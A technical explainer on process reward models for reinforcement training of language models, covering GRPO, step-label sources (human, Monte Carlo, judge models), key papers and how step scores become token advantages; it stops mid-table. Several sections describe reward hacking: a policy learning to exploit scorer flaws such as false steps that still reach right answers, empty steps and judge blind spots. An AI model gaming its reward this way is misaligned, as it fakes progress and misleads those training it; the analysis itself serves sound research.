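# Process reward models in language-model reinforcement training, and what depends on their being trustworthy

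## What a process reward model is

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores a written solution step by step. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, where a language model writes out its working and an error in one step can invalidate the steps after it. The scores have two main uses. A developer can sample many solutions to a problem and keep the one with the best scores, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to write higher-scoring text.

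The second use, training, requires more of the scorer because training raises the score in whatever way is easiest, and better mathematics is only one way to raise it. For training, a PRM is trustworthy if its scores still track correctness on the text the model learns to produce when trained against it.

### Reward, advantage and the pull of the starting model

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model under training is the *policy*. Given a problem $x$, it writes a solution $y$ one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A *step* is one unit of that solution, usually a line or a paragraph. The policy's adjustable parameters, $\theta$, fix a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for every solution it could write, and a *reward* $R(x,y)$ is a number that grades the solution. The aim of training, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) sets it out, is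 to maximize the average reward $\bar R(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. The direction in which that average climbs fastest is the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta \bar R(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; R(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

In words: sample some solutions, then shift the parameters so that each one becomes more probable in proportion to its reward.

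Multiplying by the raw reward makes the gradient noisy. If every solution gets a reward between 8 and 10, the formula pushes up the probability of all of them, and pushes only slightly harder for the good ones. So practitioners subtract a baseline, roughly the reward the policy usually gets on that problem, and multiply by the difference instead, which is called the *advantage*. Solutions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Subtracting the same baseline from every solution's reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one. The baseline can come from a second network, a *value function*, which learns to predict the reward still to come. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, writes the advantage as return minus value, $A_t = \hat R_t - V_t$.

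Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that recurs throughout the PRM literature, does without the second network. It samples a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four solutions and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, a weakness that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes.

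GRPO limits how far the policy moves in two ways. It clips each update, so that one batch of solutions cannot change the policy much, and it subtracts a penalty, $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$, for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model at the start of training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ grows as the policy puts probability on text that the starting model would hardly ever write, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty matters more with a learned scorer than with a rule, because a learned scorer is most likely to be wrong on text unlike its training data.

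In the form above, GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, whatever that token contributed, as *FIPO* (2026) points out. If a solution has nine sound lines and one mistake, training reinforces all ten or discourages all ten. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is called *credit assignment*, and step scores are one way to attempt it.

### One problem, three kinds of reward

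Take a short problem: if $3x - 1 = 5$, what is $x^2$? A policy writes:

1. Add 1 to both sides: $3x = 6$.
2. Divide both sides by 3: $x = 2$.
3. Squaring a number means adding it to itself, so $x^2 = 2 + 2 = 4$.
4. The answer is 4.

The answer is right, but line 3 is wrong. The error doesn't affect the answer because 0 and 2 are the only numbers whose double equals their square, and the number here is 2.

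A *verifiable reward* is a reward computed by a rule, commonly one that checks whether the final answer matches the known one. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a widely used set of problems. Each reference solution puts its final answer inside a box command, so a program can find the answer in a model's output, allow for equivalent ways of writing it, and compare it with the reference answer. This rule gives the solution above full marks.

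An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a learned model that gives one score for the whole solution. Developers usually train it on labels from the same answer-matching rule, so solutions like this one are labeled "correct" in its training data. How the ORM then treats a bad line 3 has to be tested, and the result is less obvious than it seems.

A PRM scores each step given the problem and everything written so far. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the usual form as

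$$r_t = \sigma\big(f(x, s_{1:t})\big) \in (0,1)$$

where $s_{1:t}$ are the first $t$ steps, $f$ is the learned network and $\sigma$ squashes its output into the range from 0 to 1. A good PRM would score lines 1 and 2 near 1 and line 3 near 0.

This difference affects training. Suppose the other solutions in the group reach wrong answers. The verifiable reward then gives all four lines a positive advantage, and the policy becomes more likely to square numbers by doubling them. If $x$ is 3 in the next problem, doubling gives 6 instead of 9.

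*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing better at the task it is meant to measure. All three kinds of reward are vulnerable to it. Zheng and colleagues rate ORMs as the most resistant, PRMs as more vulnerable (to padding, for instance), and badly specified rules as the easiest to exploit. They argue that ORMs are resistant because they rely on ground-truth answers. This is true of an ORM's training labels, but when the ORM scores a new solution during policy training, it has no answer key and relies on a learned guess, which the policy can exploit. The ranking makes more sense if "ORM" includes any check of the final answer, as it does in parts of this literature.

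### "This step is correct" and "a right answer is likely from here"

A step score can mean either of two things, and papers often slide from one to the other.

A high score for a step can mean that the step is correct, which is a fact about the text. Line 3 above is false, whoever wrote it and whatever comes next. A high score can also mean that the solution is likely to reach a right answer from that step, which is a forecast. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines this likelihood as the success probability of the solution so far. The usual way to estimate it, as the paper describes, is to sample $N$ continuations from the current step and divide the number that reach the known answer, $K_t$, by $N$. Labels made this way are called *Monte Carlo labels*.

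The two readings give opposite scores for line 3. The correctness score should be near 0 because the step is wrong. The forecast is near 1 because the solution already contains the number 4, and almost any continuation will report it.

A correct step can also have a low forecast. Suppose a policy is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 200 and begins $1+2=3$, $3+3=6$, $6+4=10$. Every line is true, but if the policy continues this way, it has 196 additions left and will probably get one of them wrong. If one continuation in eight reaches the correct answer, 20,100, the forecast for the third step is 0.125.

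Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the name PRM for scorers that judge whether a step is correct, and call those that forecast eventual success value models. They argue that training a PRM on Monte Carlo labels makes its scores partly forecasts. According to *SCAN* (2025), a PRM built from such labels estimates only the chance that the "completer model", the one that wrote the continuations, will reach the correct answer. A proper value function learns from the current policy's own attempts and changes as the policy changes. A PRM with Monte Carlo labels is more like a value function frozen at one moment, often for a different model, so its forecasts can become outdated as training changes the policy.

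The meaning of the step scores also affects how they should be combined into a grade for the whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying the scores gives a sensible grade. If each score forecasts the final outcome, the last one already accounts for the earlier steps, and multiplying counts the same evidence repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge.

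### Uesato and colleagues on grade-school problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The researchers tracked two error rates. *Final-answer error* is the share of the 1,319 test problems that a system gets wrong. *Reasoning error*, which they call trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Human annotators measured reasoning error on 200 problems per system.

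In the most outcome-based setup, the model was given five worked examples in its prompt and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right final answer. In the most process-based setup, it learned to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. The team also trained an outcome reward model (ORM) on final-answer labels and a process reward model (PRM) on human labels for 1,560 solutions. Annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, which the instructions defined as a step that is incorrect or one from which the right solution is no longer reachable "without undoing that step". The definition behind the first set of labels therefore already included both meanings of a step score.

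The reinforcement learning method was expert iteration, which generates many candidates, fine-tunes the policy on the best ones, and repeats. With the PRM, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each step and continued the solution from the one with the highest score. At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions and chose an answer by majority vote or by a vote weighted by reward-model scores.

| Training of the policy | Vote at test time | Reasoning error (%) | Final-answer error (%) |
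|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Final answers only | ORM-weighted | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| Imitation | ORM-weighted | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| Imitation | PRM-weighted | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with ORM | ORM-weighted | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with PRM | PRM-weighted | 3.8 | 12.9 |

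Outcome feedback produced nearly as many correct final answers as process feedback and needed far less labelling. But it led to worse reasoning, and a policy trained only on final answers reached right answers through wrong steps about one time in five. In one example, which was chosen for being especially bad, the model has to say how many face masks someone uses every two days. It calculates six a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubles six to get the correct answer of 12.

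Surprisingly, the ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, though it was never trained on them, and with final-answer correctness, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer in order to check it. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right number. The experiment doesn't support the idea that a PRM beats an ORM. The reasoning-error figures of 3.4, 3.5 and 3.8 are indistinguishable, since the ranges that reflect disagreement between raters run from about 0 to 7. The PRM also started from the ORM's parameters, so the two models were not independent.

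This was also an early case of training a policy on step scores, so it bears directly on trustworthiness. The PRM stayed fixed while the policy trained, and people who read the policy's solutions afterwards found few bad steps. That is mildly reassuring, but the policy was optimized only lightly against the PRM, with at most five rounds of fine-tuning and the best round kept. Training with the PRM also improved the policy only slightly. When each policy wrote one solution, with no scorer to choose among samples, final-answer error was 41.1% after imitation, 35.0% after further training on final answers, 34.4% after training with the PRM and 31.2% after training with the ORM.

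### Lightman and colleagues on competition problems

OpenAI made PRMs popular the following year with a result on harder problems, using far more labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024; first circulated in May 2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 to write and score solutions to MATH problems. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. It graded each solution by the product of the step scores, interpreted as the probability that every step is correct.

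Their test was *best-of-N*, which samples $N$ solutions from a fixed model, keeps the one the scorer ranks highest, and checks its final answer. On 500 held-out problems with 1,860 solutions each, the PRM's pick was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's pick and 69.6% for the most common answer, which needs no scorer. The PRM's lead widened as $N$ grew, which is encouraging because a larger pool holds more wrong solutions that the PRM might score too highly. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM's pick was right 72.9% of the time, the ORM's 63.8%, and the most common answer 61.3%.

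The two scorers had trained on different data: the ORM's set was about ten times larger, and the PRM's was weighted towards wrong solutions that earlier versions of the PRM had scored highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every scorer trained on the same solutions, with the large PRM supplying the labels instead of humans. Scorers trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every data size, which is better evidence for process supervision than the headline figures.

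Later results are less favorable to PRMs. Zhang and colleagues ran best-of-8 on seven benchmarks, using solutions from a newer model. Majority vote averaged 66.2%. A PRM they trained on PRM800K averaged 64.9%, and every PRM they tested from other groups also scored below majority vote. Their own largest PRM reached 69.3%, just above the 68.9% of an ORM of the same size. Larger pools do not always help either. On one benchmark in *SPRM* (2026), accuracy with Math-Shepherd, an early PRM with Monte Carlo labels, falls from 60.5% to 57.0% as the pool grows, while majority vote rises from 58.8% to 72.0%. Best-of-N also grades only the final answer, so a PRM that accepts a false step such as "squaring means adding it to itself" still gets full credit if the solution it picks ends in the correct answer.

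None of this involved training a policy on the scores. Lightman and colleagues write, "We do not attempt to improve the generator with reinforcement learning". The 78.2% shows that step scores were good for choosing among solutions a fixed model had already written, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that they make good rewards. In that setting, a step that the PRM wrongly scores highly does harm only when the model happens to produce it. If a policy in training produces such a step, the step gets a positive advantage and the policy writes it more often from then on.

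## How step labels are made and what each kind gets wrong

Many of the wrong steps that a PRM scores highly are of kinds that were mislabeled in its training data. The labels can come from people, sampled continuations, or a second language model acting as a judge. Each source produces different kinds of errors, so the source affects which flaws a policy trained against the PRM can exploit.

### Human labels: PRM800K

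For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of solutions to MATH problems as positive, neutral or negative. A fine-tuned GPT-4 had written the solutions, one step per line. The instructions defined a neutral step as reasonable in context, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative, so the negative label covers unreasonable steps as well as false ones. The labelers could see the known final answer, which sometimes cleared up their own misunderstandings, but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

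Labelers stopped at the first negative step, which kept the cost down because one mistake is enough to show that a solution is wrong. But it also meant that the PRM was never trained on steps that follow a mistake. If a solution goes wrong in line 4, the scores from line 5 onwards are extrapolation. Multiplying the scores hides this problem, since the low score for line 4 pulls down the product, but a training method that rewards each step separately would expose it.

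The full collection holds 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After dropping quality-control items and steps that labelers could not finish, the team had about 800,000 labels for training, on solutions to 12,000 problems. To join the project, labelers had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The team then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round and removed labelers whose quality fell too far.

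Human labeling time was limited, so the team used it on solutions that the PRM was likely to overrate. In each of ten rounds, they picked the wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM scored highest, had people label them, and retrained the PRM. A smaller experiment, with a large PRM in place of human labelers, suggested that choosing solutions this way needs about 2.6 times less data than choosing at random. But it skews the collection toward wrong answers: only 14.2% of the labeled solutions are correct overall, though 73.1% of the labeled steps are. Labelers would seldom have seen a false step that still led to the right answer, such as squaring 2 by doubling it, because the team selected solutions with wrong answers.

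The neutral label causes a different problem. In an early phase, people guided solutions forward one step at a time, and the solutions often got stuck in what Lightman and colleagues call "endless sequences of neutral steps", which sounded reasonable but made very slow progress. When the finished PRM scores a solution, the team counts neutral as positive. This hardly affected best-of-N accuracy (78.2%, against 77.4% with neutral counted as negative), but it means a step that is correct but useless can get a full score.

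The PRM also accepted some false steps because they look right. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a count of five ways to exchange balls of the same color, one per color, out of 30 possible exchanges, which gives 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the color Alice gave him and can return either, so there are ten ways and the probability is 1/3.

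### Monte Carlo labels: Math-Shepherd

People are slow and expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, replaced them with Monte Carlo labels. If $K$ of the completer's $N$ continuations from a step reach the known answer, the step gets one of two labels:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } K \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0\end{cases}$$

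The hard label rests on the assumption that if any continuation from a step reaches the right answer, the solution contains no error up to that point. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and a completer with 7 billion parameters to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. The drawback is computing time, since a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations.

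To see how these labels go wrong, take the question of what remainder $7^{100}$ leaves when divided by 13. The answer is 9. One solution begins:

- A1. $7^{12}$ leaves remainder 1, by Fermat's little theorem.
- A2. $100 = 8 \times 12 + 6$, so $7^{100}$ leaves the same remainder as $7^6$.

A2 is wrong, because $8 \times 12$ is 96 and the leftover is 4. Another solution begins:

- B1. $7^2 = 49$ leaves remainder 10, which is equivalent to $-3$.
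- B2. $7^{100} = (7^2)^{50}$, so it leaves the same remainder as $(-3)^{50} = 3^{50}$.

Both of these steps are right, and the problem is nearly solved: $3^3 = 27$ leaves remainder 1, so $3^{50}$ leaves the same remainder as $3^2$, which is 9. Suppose the completer writes eight continuations from each step, with these results:

| Step | Is it correct? | Continuations that reach 9 | Soft label | Hard label |
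|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| A2 | No | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
| B1 | Yes | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B2 | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

After A2, three continuations recheck the division, replace the 6 with a 4 and get 9. The other five continue with $7^6$ and get 12. After B2, all eight try to multiply out $3^{50}$ and make a mistake. The hard label therefore accepts A2, which is false, and rejects B2, which is true. The soft label does no better, because it ranks A2 above both B1 and B2, so no cut-off can reject A2 and keep the other two.

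*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes both errors to labels that depend on what the sampling policy does after the step, rather than on the step alone. It first accounts for self-correction when assigning labels, which would help with A2, and then refines doubtful labels as the PRM trains.

Drawing more continuations makes it more likely that a wrong step will get a hard label of correct. If the completer recovers from a wrong step with probability $q$, the chance of this error with $N$ continuations is $1 - (1-q)^N$. When $q$ is 5%, that is 19% for four continuations, 34% for eight and 96% for 64. Labeling a right step as wrong becomes less likely as $N$ grows, but with eight continuations it is still common on hard problems. If the completer succeeds from a right step one time in ten, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time.

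This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones on 86% of steps at $N = 4$. As $N$ rose further, that agreement fell, which they attributed to false positives, while the soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. The 86% comes from grade-school problems, and with 160 steps it could be off by about five points either way. Label quality also depends on the completer knowing the material, and it dropped markedly when the team removed the tested questions from the completer's training data.

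Math-Shepherd found that, on MATH, a PRM trained on its automatic labels picked better solutions than one trained on PRM800K's human labels. It attributes this to its dataset being about four times larger, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4 while the solutions in the test came from LLaMA models. Human labels are more accurate step by step, but a PRM trained on them can still judge another model's solutions poorly.

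### Binary search for the first error: OmegaPRM

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, an algorithm that uses binary search to find the first mistake in a solution. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and samples $k$ continuations from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the right answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second. Otherwise, it searches the first half. Repeating this takes about $k \log_2 M$ continuations for a solution of $M$ steps, compared with $kM$ for sampling from every step. For 16 steps and $k = 8$, that is 32 continuations instead of 128.

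In the paper's example, a quarter of the continuations from step 4 succeed, as do half of those from step 6 and none from step 7, so the algorithm marks step 7 as the first error.

OmegaPRM also keeps every continuation in a tree and searches the failed ones for their own first errors. It first searches failures that branch off from a point where most other continuations succeeded, on the theory that these contain mistakes the policy could have avoided. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labels from OmegaPRM and 200,000 from the step-by-step method, a 75-fold difference. Binary search alone reduces the work only about fourfold for a 16-step solution, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing continuations. They trained their PRM on a random sample of 1.5 million of the labels.

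The search works only if no check is misleading, an assumption that Luo and colleagues state. Suppose the first 12 steps are all correct, but all eight continuations from step 8 fail. The search then narrows to steps 1 to 8 and labels one of those correct steps as the first error. Suppose instead that step 3 is wrong, but one continuation from step 8 corrects it. The search then treats steps 1 to 8 as correct and looks for the first error after them.

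Both kinds of mistake depend on how hard the problem is for the completer, which recovers from almost any error on an easy problem and fails from almost any step on a very hard one. Luo and colleagues therefore had the model attempt each of their 12,000 training questions 32 times and discarded those it always or never solved. This still leaves in questions that the model solved only once, or as many as 31 times.

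### A judging model, and agreement with it

A language model can also judge whether each step is correct, which is closer to what human labelers do. Zhang and colleagues compared this with Monte Carlo labeling on the same 860,000 samples, using a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. They trained one PRM on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K, then tested all three on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step. For the easiest and hardest of its four problem sets, the table gives the share of flawed solutions in which each PRM located the first error and the share of sound solutions it accepted. F1 is the harmonic mean of those two shares, so a PRM that accepts everything scores zero.

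| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K: errors located (%) | GSM8K: sound solutions accepted (%) | Omni-MATH: errors located (%) | Omni-MATH: sound solutions accepted (%) | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.1 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 44.0 | 99.0 | 22.3 | 95.4 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |

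The Monte Carlo labels gave the best scorer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the same scorer rejected nearly half of the sound solutions, as one would expect if its completer kept failing from correct steps such as B2. The scorer trained on the judge's labels accepted almost every sound solution but missed most of the errors, even on GSM8K. Human labels did best overall with less than a third of the data, although they covered only MATH problems.

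The ranking reverses in best-of-8, where Monte Carlo labels score 65.9%, the judge's labels 65.3% and the human labels 64.9%. The gaps are small, but the order makes sense because best-of-8 checks only final answers, which are what Monte Carlo labels predict.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset clearly beat one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels but only matched one trained on all the judge's labels. In that experiment, then, filtering reduced the amount of training data without improving on the judge's labels alone. Their final PRMs, trained on filtered labels, reached an average F1 on ProcessBench of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The judge itself scored 61.2, so both PRMs were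 better at finding errors than the model that had helped label their data.

Before filtering, hard and soft Monte Carlo labels gave similar results, as they had for Wang and colleagues. After filtering, hard labels did much better. Zhang and colleagues argue that a correct step deserves a label of 1, and that a soft label such as 0.25 for B1 trains the PRM to give a low score to a step with nothing wrong in it. Without this kind of filter, Luo and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy on individual steps with soft labels and 63.3% with hard labels. The results may differ because one lucky continuation can give a wrong step a hard label of 1, and such errors matter less once a judge has screened the data.

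Agreement filtering cannot fix the labels when a solution squares 2 by doubling it. Continuations from that step reach the right answer, so the Monte Carlo labels show no error. If the judge marks the step wrong, the two sources disagree and the filter discards the solution. If the judge misses the error too, the solution stays in the training data, labeled entirely correct. The PRM therefore gets no example of a step labeled wrong inside a solution with a right answer, unless the continuations happen to fail.

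The PRMs trained on filtered labels still learned to find some of these steps. ProcessBench contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The smaller PRM located the wrong step in 56.0% of them and the larger in 64.5%, compared with 1.2% for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data and 28.2% for one trained on PRM800K. The filtered-label PRMs must have learned to recognize wrong steps from solutions that reached a wrong answer.

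### Voting over repeated judgments: ScalePRM

A single judgment can be wrong by chance, so *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used 16 judgments of every solution. The researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems from a model with 14 billion parameters, then had a 32-billion-parameter judge check them without seeing the known answers. The majority of the 16 verdicts on each step became its label. From the written verifications whose verdicts matched the majority on every step, the researchers randomly picked one as a training example. This method needs no human labelers or answer keys, but it takes about a million verifications.

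Voting improved the labels. Rahman and colleagues labeled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels, and agreed with the majority verdicts on 89% of them and with single judgments on 76%. The PRM trained on the majority verdicts scored 67.5 F1 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single judgments.

It also scored slightly higher than a PRM whose judge had seen the known answer, which scored 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that this extra information anchored the judge on the outcome. The judge tended to approve flawed steps when a solution's final answer was right and reject sound steps when the answer was wrong. Monte Carlo labels contain the same two kinds of error, but here they arise because the judge reasons backwards from the result.

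The judge with the answer beat a single judgment without it by 2.5 points, so on balance the answer helped. A vote of 16 judgments made without the answer beat that judge by 1.1 points, but the paper reports no run that combined voting with access to the answer, so this doesn't show that answers hurt. Voting still lets developers get labels of similar quality for problems that have no answer key.

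Voting removes only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a judge notices a certain kind of mistake 70% of the time, a majority vote over 15 judgments will catch it 95% of the time. If the judge notices it only 40% of the time, the vote will catch it 21% of the time. On mistakes the judge usually misses, voting does worse than a single judgment and makes the wrong label look well supported.

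### Turning labels into a scorer

The usual PRM is a *scoring* (or discriminative) model: a language model with its word-predicting output replaced by one that gives a number between 0 and 1. For a solution with $T$ labeled steps, training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big]$$

where $y_t$ is the label and $r_t$ the score. If the label is 1, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. As the sample code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows, the loss applies only at the last token of each step and ignores all the others. Lightman and colleagues had their PRM predict one of three labels at that point, while Wang and colleagues used two and found little difference.

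This loss carries labeling errors into the scores. If steps of a certain kind get the label 1 a fraction $p$ of the time, the score that minimizes the average loss is $r = p$, whether or not the steps are correct. Suppose the completer's true chance of recovering from A2 is 3 in 8. The hard label is 1 unless all eight continuations fail, so $p = 1 - (5/8)^8 \approx 0.98$. A PRM that fits its labels perfectly would score this false step at 0.98, and collecting more labels of the same kind would only bring the score closer to that number. A PRM can be more accurate than its labels only by generalizing from other, cleaner examples.

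A *generative* PRM keeps the word-predicting output and writes its verdicts as text, usually after explaining them. Its training examples are complete written verifications, and it learns to reproduce them one token at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\sum_{j} \log p_\phi\big(z_j \mid x, s_{1:T}, z_{<j}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:T}$ the solution, $z_j$ the $j$-th token of the verification and $\phi$ the PRM's parameters. To get a numerical score for a step, developers can use the probability the model assigns to the word "correct" when it writes its verdict.

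Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a generative PRM, ThinkPRM, on 1,000 verifications containing about 8,000 step labels. They asked a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to check solutions from PRM800K, and kept a verification if it had the right format, was not too long and matched the human label on every step. On ProcessBench, ThinkPRM beat a scoring PRM built from the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels, by up to 8 points of F1. The comparison somewhat overstates how little data ThinkPRM needed, because each of its examples also included a page of reasoning from a capable model, while the scoring PRM got only labels.

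The fine-tuning mattered because an unmodified reasoning model is an unreliable judge. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words of the instructions moved F1 by up to 3 to 4 points. Some outputs contained no usable verdict because the model tried to solve the problem itself or repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Training on the 1,000 examples largely fixed this in most of the models they tried.

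Their filter compares verdicts with the human labels but does not check the reasons, and they note that spurious reasoning may remain. A PRM trained this way can write a bad argument for a correct verdict. Written reasons also don't always improve the verdicts. In ScalePRM, the version that wrote only verdicts scored 67.5 F1, while the version that explained each verdict first scored 65.7.

### Errors that a policy could exploit

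An accuracy figure such as 86% counts wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally, but they do different damage once a policy trains on the scores. If the PRM rejects a correct step such as B2, the policy learns to avoid that route and may lose a good method. A wrong approval is worse because it rewards the policy for repeating a false step, so training makes that step more common.

Monte Carlo labeling can mark a wrong step as correct if the right answer can still be reached from it. A policy could then earn high scores both for making an error and for repairing it two lines later. It could also learn shortcuts, such as doubling a number instead of squaring it, that happen to give the right answer on some training problems. Some PRMs hardly depend on the intermediate steps, so a policy mainly needs a final line that looks right to score well with them. Zhang and colleagues looked at where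 the lowest step score falls in a solution, since it largely determines the overall score when step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product. For four openly available PRMs, including one trained by Math-Shepherd's method, it fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions.

With PRM800K's labels, the model being trained can exploit different flaws. True but empty lines count as good steps, and plausible miscounts like the one with Alice and Bob can get through. With a judge's labels, the model can exploit whatever mistakes the judge tends to overlook, and voting makes those it overlooks more than half the time even less likely to be caught.

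These mistakes are hard to find in advance because the labeled solutions come from models that had never trained against the scorer. PRM800K went furthest in trying, with ten rounds of searching for wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly. But one fixed model wrote all the candidates, so the search could find only mistakes that model already made. A policy in training keeps changing toward whatever the PRM rates highly.

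## How step scores become a training signal

A PRM gives each step a single score, but a policy generates one token at a time, so training needs a rule for turning step scores into an advantage for each token. The choice of rule affects what the policy learns, even with the same PRM.

### From a step's score to a token's probability

Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with the rewards that come after it as well as its own, since a step that sets up an error deserves some of the blame. The total is the action's *return*. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, give the standard form, in which the return of step $t$ in a solution of $n$ steps is

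$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the PRM's score for step $i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later scores lose weight. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 1, their returns are 1.7, 0.8 and 0.6.

Cheng and colleagues convert step rewards to token rewards by putting each step's reward on its last token and giving every other token zero. With $\gamma = 1$, all the tokens in a step have the same return because each return sums the same rewards. A per-token discount would make these returns differ and reduce the weight of later scores. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of 50 tokens, a score ten steps ahead would count for less than 1% of its value. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), which trains language-model agents with GRPO, uses undiscounted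 returns.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, includes a version for step scores. The PRM scores every step of every solution in the group, and all the scores go into a single pool $\mathbf{R}$. If $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in solution $i$, the advantage of token $t$ in that solution is

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \sum_{k\,:\,\text{end}(k)\,\ge\, t} \tilde r_{i,k}, \qquad \tilde r_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \text{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{R})}$$

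where $\text{end}(k)$ is the position of the step's last token. In words: standardize each score against the whole group, then give each token the sum of the standardized scores for its own step and the steps after it.

For example, a group might contain two five-step solutions, one sound and one with a mistake in step 3. If the ten step scores have a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.22, normalizing them turns 0.9 into +0.58, 0.6 into −0.76 and 0.2 into −2.55.

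| Step | Flawed solution: score | Flawed solution: advantage | Sound solution: score | Sound solution: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −2.90 | 0.9 | +2.90 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −3.48 | 0.9 | +2.32 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −4.07 | 0.9 | +1.74 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −1.52 | 0.9 | +1.16 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.76 | 0.9 | +0.58 |

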